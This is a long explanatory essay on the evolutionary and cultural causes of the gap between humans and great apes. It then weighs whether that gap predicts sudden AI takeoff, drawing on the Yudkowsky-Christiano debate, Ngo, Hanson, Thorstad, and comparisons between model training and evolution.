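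The cerebral cortex makes up about 75% of the brain's mass in humans and 73% in chimpanzees, so its share has hardly changed. Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region* (2016) reports 9 billion cortical neurons in gorillas and orangutans and 6 to 7 billion in chimpanzees. Humans have 16 billion, about two and a half times as many as chimpanzees. The study it describes also found that the prefrontal region, which neuroscientists associate with planning, doesn't hold a larger share of these neurons in humans than in other primates.

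Herculano-Houzel concludes that human abilities come mainly from the number of neurons. But her own trends predict 25 billion neurons in the cortex of a primate with a brain as large as ours, so the human cortex has about a third fewer than expected. Cell counts also don't measure how neurons connect, and other researchers have reported differences in the nerve fibers of the human prefrontal region.

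Other apes may have fewer neurons than humans because they can't get enough energy to support more. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* suggests that human ancestors overcame a limit on the energy available for neurons. Cooking is one proposed way they did this, since cooked food yields more energy and takes less chewing and digestion. The extra energy would explain how they could support a larger brain, but not why a larger brain was an advantage.

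### Gradual growth or sudden jumps

Brains don't fossilize, so researchers measure endocranial volume, the space inside the skull. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* gives about 350 milliliters for the earliest hominins and an average of 1,499 for *Homo sapiens* late in the last ice age. Most of the increase came after the genus *Homo* appeared about 2.5 million years ago. *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited* finds a steep upturn at that time. Growth from the 450 milliliters of *Australopithecus* to about 1,400 in three million years averages less than 0.01 milliliters per 25-year generation.

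Not every hominin evolved a large brain. *Homo floresiensis*, which lived on the Indonesian island of Flores until about 50,000 years ago, had a brain of around 430 milliliters. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* notes that it nevertheless made sophisticated tools.

The overall increase in brain size could have happened in two ways. Brains might have grown gradually within each species, or each species' brain size might have stayed roughly constant while larger-brained species appeared in short bursts of change and outlasted the others. A chart of brain size over time could look much the same in both cases.

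In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) tried to separate brain growth within species from differences between species. They collected measurements of 285 fossil skulls and split each skull's age into the average age of its species and how much earlier or later than that average the individual lived. Later members of a species had larger brains than earlier members, after allowing for body mass and for how closely the species were related. The average age of a species had no separate effect on brain size, and neither did the number of times its line had branched. Brains grew faster within more recent species.

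Many of the inputs were uncertain, so Püschel and colleagues repeated the analysis 1,000 times with different body masses, dates and family trees. For the 184 skulls without an individual body mass estimate, they drew a value at random from the range for the species. The main result held across the repeated analyses.

Brain size doesn't have to increase smoothly within a species. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* argues that long periods with little change don't fit a steady process within species. *Through Time and Across Traits* (Ben‐Dor and Barkai, 2026) cites work by Gingerich that could reconcile the two views. Gingerich divided the record into four phases that alternate between little change and directional growth, with the first growth phase beginning about 2 million years ago. The paper also cites Du and colleagues, who attributed 64% to 88% of the overall trend to change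 within lineages.

It is harder to establish that natural selection steadily favored larger brains. *Evolutionary drivers of encephalization and facial reduction in the genus Homo* (Hubbe and Harvati, 2026) tested how well six models of evolution fit the shape and size of 87 skulls. One model was a random walk, in which each step is as likely to go up as down. For the main change in braincase shape on the line to modern humans, the random walk received 96% of the statistical support and steady directional selection less than 4%. Braincase size best fit a model in which size varies around a stable average.

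These results don't directly contradict those of Püschel and colleagues, because Hubbe and Harvati could not measure brain size relative to body size. They also sorted the skulls on the line to modern humans into only six groups, and it is hard to tell a real trend from chance with only five steps between groups. The evidence that brains grew within species is therefore stronger than the evidence about what drove the growth.

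### What the genomes add

The estimate that humans and chimpanzees differ in 1 to 2% of their DNA comes from counting the single letters that differ between matching stretches of the two genomes. *Evolutionary dynamics of pseudoautosomal region 1 in humans and great apes* gives 1.37% for the chromosomes other than X and Y. In a genome of 3 billion letters, that would be about 41 million differences, roughly half of which arose on the human line. Most of these differences probably have no effect.

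This method leaves out DNA that has no clear match because one species gained, lost, copied or rearranged it. Yoo and colleagues could examine much more of this DNA because they produced nearly complete genomes for six species of ape. Between 12.5% and 27.3% of an ape genome either failed to align with another or didn't match it one-to-one. This range covers comparisons across the apes, including more distant relatives such as the siamang, a kind of gibbon, so it isn't a new figure for the difference between humans and chimpanzees. Part of it also reflects the difficulty of aligning repetitive DNA.

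Neither percentage measures how much the differences matter, since a single copied gene can have more effect than millions of letters of repetitive DNA. The complete genomes are more useful for finding changes to investigate. Yoo and colleagues identified 3,268 regions that had changed unusually fast on the human line, more than twice as many as researchers had found in earlier, incomplete genomes. They also confirmed several human-only genes that researchers had already linked to the evolution of the frontal cortex.

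One of these, *ARHGAP11B*, is a partial copy of an older gene. Florio and colleagues (2015) introduced it into mouse embryos, which don't normally have it. The cells that produce cortical neurons multiplied more than usual, and in some embryos the normally smooth cortex began to fold. Heide and colleagues (2020) then gave the gene to marmosets, small monkeys, and the fetuses developed a larger and more folded cortex. The gene appears to have this effect because of a one-letter change that occurred after the copying. Another human-specific gene family, *NOTCH2NL*, seems to keep the same kind of cells dividing for longer before they turn into neurons.

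These experiments show that a small genetic change can enlarge a cortex, but not that it improves thinking, because the researchers examined the marmosets before birth and never tested their behavior. Researchers haven't found any gene that by itself gives humans language or reasoning.

### Children and apes on the same tests

Herrmann and colleagues (2007) ran the best-known behavioral comparison, giving the same tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. The physical tasks, such as finding a hidden reward or choosing a suitable tool, tested how well they understood space, quantities and causes. The social tasks tested whether they could copy a solution, use a pointing gesture, or work out what an experimenter was trying to do.

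On the physical tasks, the children and the chimpanzees were right about 68% of the time and the orangutans 59%. On the social tasks, the children were right about 74% of the time and the apes only 33 to 36%. Herrmann and colleagues argued that if humans simply had more general intelligence, the children should have been ahead on both. They concluded that humans have specialized skills for learning from other people, which develop early and help children acquire their other skills. They called this the cultural intelligence hypothesis.

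*Cognitive differences between orang-utan species* (Forss, Willems and colleagues, 2016) tested whether species with more chances to learn from others also evolve to be better at solving problems alone. It compared Sumatran orangutans, which are sociable in the wild, with the more solitary Bornean species. The Sumatran animals solved problems better even though both groups lived in zoos. This fits the hypothesis, but the two species could differ for many other reasons.

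De Waal and colleagues (2008) questioned whether the test by Herrmann and colleagues was fair. The experimenter was human, so the children dealt with a member of their own species and the apes did not. The children also had a parent with them, while a barrier separated the apes from the experimenter. These conditions should matter most on the social tasks, where the apes did worst.

Upbringing may matter even more. The children had grown up among people who pointed, named things and taught them, while the apes had grown up in sanctuaries. Russell and colleagues (2011) tested a few apes raised by people who communicated with them intensively. These apes did better than apes with a standard captive upbringing, especially at communication, and their scores were close to those of the children in the 2007 study. The sample was very small, but the result suggests that the original gap was partly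 due to experience.

Kliesch makes a related proposal about the first year of life. As Moore (2025) explains it in *Information-seeking in humans and great apes*, young chimpanzees can soon move around and explore alone, but human babies can't, so they spend their time watching their caregivers. This could make humans lifelong social learners. If so, slow physical development might account for some of the difference in social skills between humans and apes.

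The scores are also hard to compare because the children were toddlers, while the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, according to *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*. Ten-year-old children would do much better on the physical tasks than toddlers. The equal physical scores therefore show that the human advantage in social learning appears earlier than the one in physical understanding. Ravens did about as well as great apes in that paper, which suggests that the tasks may be too easy to reveal everything that distinguishes a human mind.

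### Knowledge that builds up

The cultural intelligence hypothesis is part of a broader explanation based on cumulative culture, knowledge that builds up across generations through learning from others. The psychologist Michael Tomasello, who took part in the 2007 study, compares this buildup to a ratchet. Once people copy an invention accurately, the next generation can improve it without reinventing it. After enough improvements, people use tools and methods that nobody could have worked out alone.

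The anthropologist Joseph Henrich supports this with stories of lost explorers. In 1861, the explorers Burke and Wills ran short of food in a part of Australia where Aboriginal people lived well. They ate nardoo, a local fern, without the preparation that removes most of its harmful effects, and starved. They had large human brains but lacked the knowledge that local people had built up over generations.

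Experiments also show that learning spreads differently among chimpanzees and children. Dean and colleagues (2012) built a puzzle box with three stages, each harder than the last and with a better reward. After 30 hours with the box, only one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the third stage. In five of eight groups of young children, at least two children reached it much sooner, and the children who succeeded had often received help or teaching from others. But chimpanzees can sometimes learn from others a skill they don't work out on their own. Van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) gave sanctuary chimpanzees a task that none solved in three months. After the researchers trained one animal in each group, 14 others learned the skill.

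Supporters of the theory add a feedback loop to explain why human brains grew. A larger brain can store more of what others know. That knowledge helps people survive and get more food, which supplies the energy a larger brain needs. As the stock of useful knowledge grows, the ability to learn it becomes more valuable, so natural selection favors still larger brains and better learning. Muthukrishna and colleagues (2018) simulated this process and found that it takes off only under a narrow set of conditions, including that individuals copy one another very accurately. This might explain why it happened in only one lineage.

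The accelerating brain growth that Püschel and colleagues found fits such a loop, but other loops could produce it too. *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?* treats the Machiavellian intelligence hypothesis as the main alternative. On that view, individuals benefited from outwitting others in their group, so as others became cleverer, each had to become cleverer to keep up. Fossil skulls can't show whether this competition or cultural learning drove the growth.

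### The gap between brains and technology

Technology has tracked brain size poorly, which suggests that brain size did not directly determine it. According to Ben-Dor and Barkai, the number of steps needed to make a stone tool stayed nearly flat until about 600,000 years ago, although brains had been growing for well over a million years by then. Skulls from about 300,000 years ago already held brains of modern size, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago, 96% of the way through that period, and industry has existed for less than 0.1% of it. *Why did the human brain size evolve?* notes that brains became somewhat smaller towards the end of this period.

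Cumulative culture offers an explanation, because knowledge can grow while brains stay the same. Henrich (2004) described how the pace might depend on the number of people who share what they know. In his model, N learners all try to copy the most skilled person. Most do worse, by an amount α on average, but their results vary by an amount β, so a lucky or inventive learner sometimes does better. The average skill then changes each generation by:

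change in skill = β × (ln N + 0.577) − α

If a skill is so hard to copy that α is seven times β, a group needs about 620 learners to maintain it. If α is eight times β, the group needs about 1,670. Smaller groups gradually lose the skill even though their members are just as intelligent. Henrich used the model to explain why people in Tasmania lost several technologies after rising seas cut them off from mainland Australia.

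Vaesen and colleagues (2016) disputed the model's assumptions and argued that the archaeological evidence doesn't show population size driving changes in technology. For instance, people may not all copy the best performer, and a harsh environment may require more elaborate tools regardless of population size. Climate may also explain when farming began, since the last ice age ended shortly before. We can therefore be much more confident that brain growth didn't cause the recent acceleration than that population growth did.

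### Language, reasoning and working memory

Some researchers think cumulative culture resulted from another change in the human mind. Language is the most obvious candidate. Berwick and Chomsky, in *Why Only Us* (2016), argue that humans acquired one new mental operation, which combines two items into a unit and can then combine that unit with others. In their view, this made grammar possible and also gave people a new way to think. Others see language mainly as a way to pass on knowledge, in which case it would strengthen the cultural ratchet rather than be an alternative explanation.

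Speech leaves few traces, so nobody knows when language began. Yoo and colleagues found a possible genetic clue in *ADCYAP1*, a gene that is less active in certain human motor neurons than in those of macaques. Songbirds show a similar reduction in the brain cells they use to learn songs. The change may be related to control of the voice, which is only one part of language.

Penn, Holyoak and Povinelli (2008) argue that the main change was in general reasoning. In their view, other animals can learn that two things look alike or tend to occur together, but only humans can reason about relations between relations, as in an analogy. This ability would help people use tools, use language and understand other people's intentions. The equal scores of children and apes on physical tasks in the 2007 study seem to count against this view, but the ability might appear only after the age of two and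 a half. Supporters can also argue that copying alone never improves anything, so someone has to think of the improvements. Henrich's stories about explorers show that reasoning can't replace inherited knowledge, but people may still have needed reasoning to build up that knowledge.

A third proposal is that humans evolved better working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. Coolidge and Wynn argue that this improvement allowed modern humans to plan further ahead and make more complicated tools. Read (2008) estimated that chimpanzees can keep only about two things in mind at once, which might prevent them from following a long sequence of steps. But Inoue and Matsuzawa (2007) found that a young chimpanzee named Ayumu could remember the positions of briefly displayed numerals better than university students could, though later studies found that people could match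 him after practice. The task tests quick visual memory, which may have little to do with the memory needed for planning.

These explanations are hard to test separately because the abilities support each other. A person with more working memory can follow longer sentences, someone who understands language can learn more from others, and learning from others gives people better ways to reason.

### What researchers agree on about the cause

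Few researchers dispute that accumulated knowledge explains most of the difference between people today and people 50,000 years ago, since their brains were at least as large as ours. Researchers also broadly agree that humans learn from each other more, and more accurately, than other apes do. They disagree about what made this possible, and how much of this ability children inherit rather than learn.

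Tomasello's answer is "shared intentionality", the ability and motivation to pursue goals together with others. But *Life history impacts on infancy and the evolution of human social cognition* objects that the benefits of widespread cooperation today can't explain why the ability first evolved, because natural selection doesn't favor a trait for benefits that come only later. Explanations based on cumulative culture have the same problem. Better copying is most useful when others already know a lot worth copying, so supporters have to explain why it was useful at the start.

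Ben-Dor and Barkai list about two dozen explanations of human evolution and say that none is widely accepted as a unifying explanation. They argue that many of these are compatible, because some explain how bodies could support large brains and others explain what large brains were for. They also distinguish problems that a species can solve once, such as adapting to a new habitat, from problems that grow as the species responds to them. In their view, only a growing problem can explain change that continued in one direction for about two million years.

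Ben-Dor and Barkai's preferred example of a growing problem is hunting. They propose that hominins gradually killed off the largest animals and then needed more skill to live on smaller ones. Cumulative culture and social competition may also have posed growing problems, and Ben-Dor and Barkai accept that human evolution may not have had a single cause. If Hubbe and Harvati are right that steady selection played little part, all of these theories may also have less sustained change to explain.

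## Whether the step from ape to human predicts sudden gains in AI

Some forecasters treat the human case as a warning about takeoff, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Their argument has five steps:

1. Human and chimpanzee brains share a general design, and only a few million years of evolution separate them.
2. Humans are vastly more powerful than chimpanzees.
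3. So a small change in a brain can produce a vast change in power.
4. AI systems resemble brains in this respect.
5. So a small change in an AI system might take it far beyond human ability with little warning.

The third step is doubtful if accumulated culture, rather than the brain itself, produced most of the power. The argument also lacks a timescale for "sudden." The roughly 6 million years since humans and chimpanzees separated are the last 1% of the 600 million years that cover most of the history of nervous systems. A ten-year AI project with the same proportions would go from chimpanzee to human level in its last five weeks. Most of the growth in human power came after farming began 12,000 years ago, and would fit into the project's last two hours. Measured in human lives, however, that growth was not sudden, because 12,000 years is about 480 generations.

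Paul Christiano's definition avoids this problem. He calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year, compared with about 3% now, so even his slow takeoff would mean faster world growth than any in economic history.

### Yudkowsky's case in 2008 and 2013

*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts that contain the best-known versions of the argument. "Foom" was their word for AI that rapidly improves its own abilities. In a post from November 2008, Yudkowsky imagined a conversation before humans existed. A believer predicts that hominids will soon outdo evolution at designing things. A skeptic answers that chimpanzees share 95% of the hominids' genes, so chimpanzees should be 95% as good at trading ideas. We know the skeptic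 is wrong, so similar designs don't guarantee similar results.

A believer in sudden gains can't say exactly why chimpanzees fall behind humans. Human learning may compound during childhood, or slightly better abstractions may make the search for solutions much faster. Chimpanzees may also lack a single component that makes a whole new kind of ability possible.

In his next post, Yudkowsky suggested that the cause was a cascade, in which one improvement made the next more likely. For example, modeling other individuals might have improved hominids' models of themselves, which helped language develop. Language might then have led to politics, which rewarded anyone who could outwit the others. Evolution could have worked at a constant rate and still produced what looks like a jump. He admitted that this was a guess, that it rested on a single case, and that evolution works very differently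 from human thought.

Yudkowsky also described how a regular process can change suddenly. In the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, each splitting uranium atom released neutrons that could split others. If each split causes 0.999 further splits on average, a single split leads to about 1,000 in total and the reaction dies out. At 1.001, the reaction keeps growing until something stops it. Fermi's reactor reached 1.0006, and its intensity doubled every two minutes. Yudkowsky thought that an AI system able to improve itself might cross a similar threshold.

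Yudkowsky's technical report *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) tried to use human evolution to set a limit on how quickly the returns to intelligence diminish. Brains use a lot of energy, so natural selection would not have kept enlarging them unless the extra ability improved reproductive success enough to make up for it. Humans also developed science without needing brains a thousand times as large as an ape's. Yudkowsky concluded that returns on added brainpower did not fall steeply between apes and humans.

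This is evidence about how much a larger brain helped its owner survive and reproduce, which may differ from how much it helps with science. If people needed larger brains mainly to outwit their rivals, the benefit could have stayed high without any corresponding gain in general ability. It is also uncertain how steadily selection favored larger brains.

### What evolution was selecting for

In his reply, which the wiki entry *Changing selection pressures argument* traces to a 2018 blog post, Christiano doesn't dispute that humans pulled ahead quickly. He argues that natural selection favored chimpanzees that survived and had offspring as chimpanzees, and being better at science or at passing on knowledge would hardly have helped them. An animal can therefore be a small change away from much greater technological ability without evolution ever making that change. Once circumstances changed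 and those skills began to help with survival and reproduction, they could improve very quickly.

AI developers, by contrast, select for usefulness all the time, so they have every reason to look now for simple changes that would make their systems much more useful. An AI system with a brain as limited as a chimpanzee's would therefore be much more useful than a chimpanzee. Christiano has suggested that a mind only as smart as a crow might easily beat humans at science and engineering if it were designed for them. In that case, useful AI would arrive early and improve in many steps.

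Paul Christiano's post *arguments about fast takeoff* argues for expecting gradual progress because a worse version of something is easier to build, and a slightly worse version of very powerful AI would have almost as much impact. He thought this reasoning had a good record in the history of technology, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. Nuclear weapons depend on the chain reaction that Yudkowsky used as his model.

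Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that Christiano had explained why evolution didn't select for human abilities, but not why a small change to a chimpanzee's brain was enough to produce them. Selection for making hand axes and outwitting rivals produced a brain that could also build nuclear plants. He argued that this shows a modest change to an ape's brain can open up many fields at once, whatever evolution was selecting for, and that engineers might come across a similar change. He also rejected the idea that a design with 95% of the parts should have a similar share of the impact, since no chimpanzee has traveled a tenth of the way to the Moon.

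Yudkowsky accepted much of Christiano's technical point. He thought it plausible that the first AI systems with general abilities would be cruder than chimpanzee brains, because developers would aim for generality. But he saw no reason why they would then need years to become far more capable, especially if a developer gave them 100 times as much computation.

### Was culture an oversight?

The AI researcher Richard Ngo examined Christiano's reply in *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020). He focused on culture because so much intellectual work builds on other people's knowledge. If apes lack culture only because evolution did not select for it, a little selection should make them much better cultural learners. But if culture is of little use until an animal has other abilities, even a developer who aims for it from the start might see no gain for a long time and then a sudden one.

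Ngo considered three explanations for why other animals have so little culture, and gave a rough probability that each is the most important.

| Explanation | Probability | Which view it favors |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced cultural skills aren't useful without near-human abilities of other kinds | 40% | Sudden |
| They would be useful, but evolution doesn't select for them directly | 45% | Gradual |
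| They are too complex to evolve without those other abilities | 15% | Sudden |

The first explanation draws on a simple property of copying. Suppose each learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, and one failure ends the chain. The average number of attempts up to and including the first failure is:

average chain = 1/(1 − p)

Raising copying accuracy from 50% to 55% lengthens the chain only from 2 to 2.2, while raising it from 90% to 95% doubles the chain from 10 to 20, and at 99% it reaches 100. Steady progress in copying can therefore make culture useful quite suddenly. But some skills are harder to copy than others. A species that can pass on fishing long before house-building might gain culture one skill at a time, which would make the change more gradual.

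The second explanation fits the fact that language needs both a speaker and a listener, so the first individual with a talent for it gains little. Listeners also have to trust speakers, and speakers need a reason to share what they know. Ngo pointed out that animals have overcome similar obstacles to other kinds of cooperation, often by helping relatives first. He also found it plausible that a few thousand years of deliberate breeding could give chimpanzees useful cultural skills.

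Christiano's argument also requires developers to do better than evolution. Ngo doubted that they would notice every simple and powerful improvement, since AI researchers largely dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticized an early version in their book *Perceptrons*. He also asked whether anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted how much it could do for chimpanzees.

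If good ideas multiply what computers can do, an idea overlooked for ten years produces a larger jump when someone finds it, because computers have become far more powerful in the meantime. If computation can instead substitute for ideas, its steady growth makes progress smoother. Ngo guessed that AI had moved from the second situation towards the first. Developers may also fail to select for the ability they want, because they train systems on tasks that are easy to measure and hope the skills carry over.

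Ngo gave a 50% chance that some simple changes would make animals much better at culture, and a 30% chance that humans will continually pursue all the simple, powerful changes to their AI systems. If Christiano's reply requires both, and they are independent, it has only a 15% chance of being right. Yet Ngo moved only slightly towards expecting a sudden takeoff. He considered the whole discussion speculative and thought these arguments were only a small part of what should determine a forecast.

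The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah objected that Christiano's point can hold even if developers aren't cleverer than evolution, as long as they select for something different. A physics student who turns to abstract algebra may make sudden progress in it, thanks to years of related practice. The student could have learned algebra earlier but wasn't trying to. On this view, what matters is whether developers are already selecting for general usefulness. They mostly are, though perhaps only indirectly, given Ngo's point about measurable tasks.

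### Systems that start with human culture

The economist Robin Hanson explained the human lead differently in his exchange with Yudkowsky. He observed that chimpanzees could not acquire useful changes in hominid brains, because genes rarely cross between species. Among humans, useful ideas spread by imitation and conversation, so nobody who has one first stays far ahead for long. His example was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart wanted to use better tools to build still better ones, but his team came nowhere near taking over the computer industry. Hanson thought this was because useful tools need thousands of small insights from many people.

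Yudkowsky replied that a better brain design can't spread the way a better computer mouse can, because no person can install an improved cortex. Hanson answered that AI systems could install improved designs, so the important question was what would stop one system's improvements from reaching the rest. Developments since then favor Hanson on this point. Several companies have built language models of broadly similar design, and some of these companies let anyone download their models' parameters.

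In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson also sees little sign of a single breakthrough in the human brain, and attributes language and cultural evolution to several modest improvements. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, adds that the great leap in understanding unfolded gradually as culture developed, rather than soon after the split from chimpanzees, and sped up in recent centuries with science and mathematics.

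A comment in the forum thread *any rebuttals of christiano and ai impacts on takeoff speeds* argues that prehistoric people may have had nearly the same potential to learn as modern people but lacked the education to use it. The brain's potential could therefore have risen sharply long before the results were visible. A machine with a similar rise in potential could learn from existing books immediately, without waiting thousands of years for someone to invent writing and science.

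Early humans had little accumulated knowledge to learn from, which limited the benefit of better learning, whereas a language model has centuries of human writing available from the first day of training. Developers also reward it from the start for using that writing. If human progress accelerated because good learners had a growing stock of knowledge to draw on, AI has already gone through the equivalent change, and its progress since then has come in many steps.

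But human writing may not be the last source of knowledge that AI systems learn from. *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* points out that most of what other animals learn is lost when they die. A company can copy a trained model's parameters exactly, so thousands of copies can have a new skill as soon as one model has it. In the copying formula, p would be 1 and the chain would never break. Today's models mostly learn during training, and much of what a copy works out while doing a task is lost unless developers train it into a later version. If systems begin to keep and share such discoveries routinely, they could build a culture of their own without the delays of childhood and schooling. The human case gives some reason to take this possibility seriously, but it doesn't give a good estimate of how fast such a culture would grow.

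### A new slope on a chart

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence, used human evolution for a more modest purpose in a December 2024 talk at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. He predicted that progress from training larger models on more text would end because there is only one internet. He then showed a chart of brain mass against body mass, with logarithmic scales on both axes. Mammals in general lie near one straight line, while hominids follow a steeper one. He took the hominids' steeper line as a precedent for finding a new kind of scaling when an old one runs out.

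A straight line on a log-log chart of brain mass against body mass means that brain mass is proportional to body mass raised to a power equal to the line's slope. For mammals the slope is around 0.75, so an animal twice as heavy has a brain about 1.7 times as heavy. In the human lineage, brains grew from about 450 to 1,400 milliliters. If bodies grew from 40 to 60 kilograms, the slope was ln(1,400/450) / ln(60/40), or about 2.8. At that slope, doubling body mass would make the brain about seven times as large.

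The comparison has several weaknesses. The mammal line mostly compares living species, whereas the hominid line follows one group of relatives through time. Nobody thinks the hominids' larger bodies caused their brains to grow so much. Herculano-Houzel also found that the human brain has about as many neurons as expected for a primate brain of its weight, so by that measure humans still fit the earlier trend. Finally, the chart shows only the size of brains, not what they could do.

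Even if we accept the chart, it suggests a change of slope, not a jump. The closest equivalent in AI is probably OpenAI's reasoning models, introduced a few months before the talk, which gave developers a new way to turn computation into performance.

### Does the trend continue above the human level?

We can't learn from apes and humans what happens beyond human intelligence, because the evolutionary record stops at humans. Human brains stopped evolving to be larger, perhaps because of their energy needs or the difficulty of giving birth to large-headed babies. Neither limit applies to machines, though other limits might.

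In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) doubts that intelligence can keep growing rapidly through many rounds of self-improvement. He criticizes Chalmers for arguing that smarter designers build proportionally smarter machines from a single comparison between Alan Turing and an average person. Thorstad calls this evidence "local rather than global" because one point on a curve can't show how the curve continues. The same objection applies to the step from ape to human, which is also a single comparison.

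His main reason for expecting a slowdown is that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s it produced less than one. Small declines in the rate of improvement add up over many generations of AI. If each generation designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, the fiftieth successor is 117 times as intelligent as the original. If the gain shrinks by a tenth each time, from 10% to 9% to 8.1% and so on, no successor ever becomes three times as intelligent as the original.

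The usual reply is that the amount of research would grow too, because better AI systems can do more of it. The outcome depends on how quickly research becomes harder compared with how quickly the systems doing it improve. Suppose the first doubling of ability takes 12 months, and each doubling also doubles the amount of research the systems do per month.

| Research needed for each doubling, compared with the one before | Months for the first four doublings |
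|---|---|
| 1.14 times as much | 12, 6.8, 3.9, 2.2 |
| 1.5 times as much | 12, 9, 6.8, 5.1 |
| 2 times as much | 12, 12, 12, 12 |
| 3 times as much | 12, 18, 27, 41 |

The first row comes from one of Thorstad's own examples. The number of transistors on a chip doubled about every two years from 1971 to 2014, while the productivity of chip research fell 18-fold. That decline was spread over about 21 doublings, so each one needed only about 14% more research effort than the last. Diminishing returns on this scale wouldn't prevent acceleration if each doubling also doubled the research effort.

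Thorstad's other objections suggest that sudden gains in AI are unlikely. Some parts of AI development, such as building factories and running experiments, may not speed up. If AI made nine-tenths of the work instantaneous and the rest took as long as before, the whole process would be only ten times as fast. Thorstad also cites a study by Thompson and colleagues of chess, Go, protein folding and other tasks, in which exponential growth in computation brought only linear gains in performance. On that evidence, doubling the computation doesn't double a system's ability, though it does allow twice as many copies to run.

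The finding about linear gains depends partly on the choice of scale. Chess and Go players are usually rated on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means expected odds of ten to one. Each further 400 points multiplies those odds by ten, so linear growth in Elo is exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Thorstad wrote that nobody had supplied a plausible measure of performance with consistent exponential growth. METR's time horizons, first published the following year, are a candidate for such a measure.

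Thorstad's case is strong against growth that continues through many orders of magnitude, but much weaker against a short burst. If research ran ten times as fast for one year before bottlenecks slowed it, it would make a decade of progress in that year, and most people would call that sudden. His article includes an example of a confident extrapolation that failed, a 1960 model in which world population, now a little over eight billion, would become infinite by 2026.

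### What has happened since 2024

Partly capable AI has turned out to be useful, as Christiano expected. Companies pay for coding assistants that still need people to direct and check them, and investment has grown enormously even though no system can yet replace most workers. Humans have 2.5 times as many cortical neurons as chimpanzees. Training compute grew about 1,600-fold from GPT-3 (about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP) to Grok 4 (about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP), which equals about eight successive 2.5-fold increases. None of those increases produced a change close to the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Neurons and training compute are different quantities, but this is evidence against the simplest version of the argument, that a modest increase in size is enough for a sudden gain in ability.

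Yudkowsky's view has some support too. Time horizons began to grow faster in 2024, around the time reasoning models appeared, so a change in method may have produced some of the gains that used to require a much larger increase in computation. This suggests that progress can exceed the earlier trend, but the speedup was far too small for one system to leave its competitors behind within weeks.

Steady improvement in one quantity can also produce rapid improvement in another. The formula for copying also applies to an AI system working through a long task. If it makes a serious mistake in 10% of steps, it gets about 10 steps before failing on average, and at 1% it gets about 100. A gradual fall of nine percentage points in errors per step can therefore look sudden to a customer, because the system can now do a job ten times as long. How sudden human progress looks also depends on the measure,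 since brain size rose over millions of years while technology changed most in the last few centuries.

World economic growth of about 3% a year doesn't help decide between Christiano and Yudkowsky, because both would expect it if takeoff hasn't begun. Christiano expects several years of much faster growth before the most extreme changes. Yudkowsky expects regulation and slow adoption to keep output close to its trend until AI no longer needs human cooperation. A doubling of world output in four years would favor Christiano, but the absence of one would favor Yudkowsky only after takeoff was over.

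More study of apes and early humans is unlikely to settle this question. A hidden threshold in brain design, a change in what evolution selected for, and the accumulation of culture could each have produced much the same history, but they have different implications for AI. They also changed together in one lineage, so nobody can observe one without the others. Christiano has limited confidence in his view and gives a fast takeoff about a one in three chance, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. Hanson has said he would be influenced by evidence of important design differences between human and other primate brains, or by examples of single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance.

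## Whether training an AI system resembles evolution

Christiano and Yudkowsky both treated AI developers as the counterpart of natural selection, but training a model could also be compared to a child growing up. The choice of comparison affects estimates of the computation involved, which Cotra put at 10²⁴ FLOP for one lifetime and 10⁴¹ FLOP for evolution. It also affects what people conclude about sudden gains in ability and about the goals an AI system will end up with.

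### Matching training with biology

Training an AI system is easy to compare with evolution because both processes have two levels. When developers train a program to play Pac-Man, they typically use gradient descent, a procedure that repeatedly adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce a measured error. Gradient descent shapes the program, and the program plays the game. Similarly, natural selection shaped the human brain, and the brain does the thinking.

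Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, rejects the comparison between training and evolution in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021). He thinks it holds only if an automated search finds the thinking algorithm, the search does most of the design work, and the finished algorithm can build up new knowledge without further help from the search. He doesn't expect AGI to meet all three conditions. He prefers to compare evolution to the engineers who write the code, the human genome to that code, a person's lifetime of learning to training, and an adult's way of thinking to the trained model.

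His main reason is that people have always designed learning algorithms themselves. Automated search works well for algorithms that take little computation to run but are too complicated to write by hand, such as one that recognizes trucks in photographs. A learning algorithm rests on a few general principles, but a single run can occupy a supercomputer for weeks, so testing millions of candidates would take far too much computing time.

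Language models fit this scheme imperfectly because a trained model can also learn. If someone gives it the manual for an unfamiliar program, it can often use the program correctly, although its parameters stay the same. Researchers call this in-context learning. Nobody wrote the method models use to do this, so gradient descent must have produced it. Byrnes conceded that GPT-3 could learn this way, but doubted that this was the right kind of learning for AGI.

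Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, takes a position in between. In Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (2025), he called pretraining "crappy evolution", a practical way to give a model the built-in knowledge and ability that animals inherit. A zebra, for example, can run within minutes of birth, too soon to have learned how. Patel objected that the genome is too small to hold much knowledge, so evolution must mainly have supplied a way of learning. Karpathy largely agreed. He thinks pretraining supplies both knowledge and ways of learning, and that models might do better with less of the knowledge because they rely on it too much.

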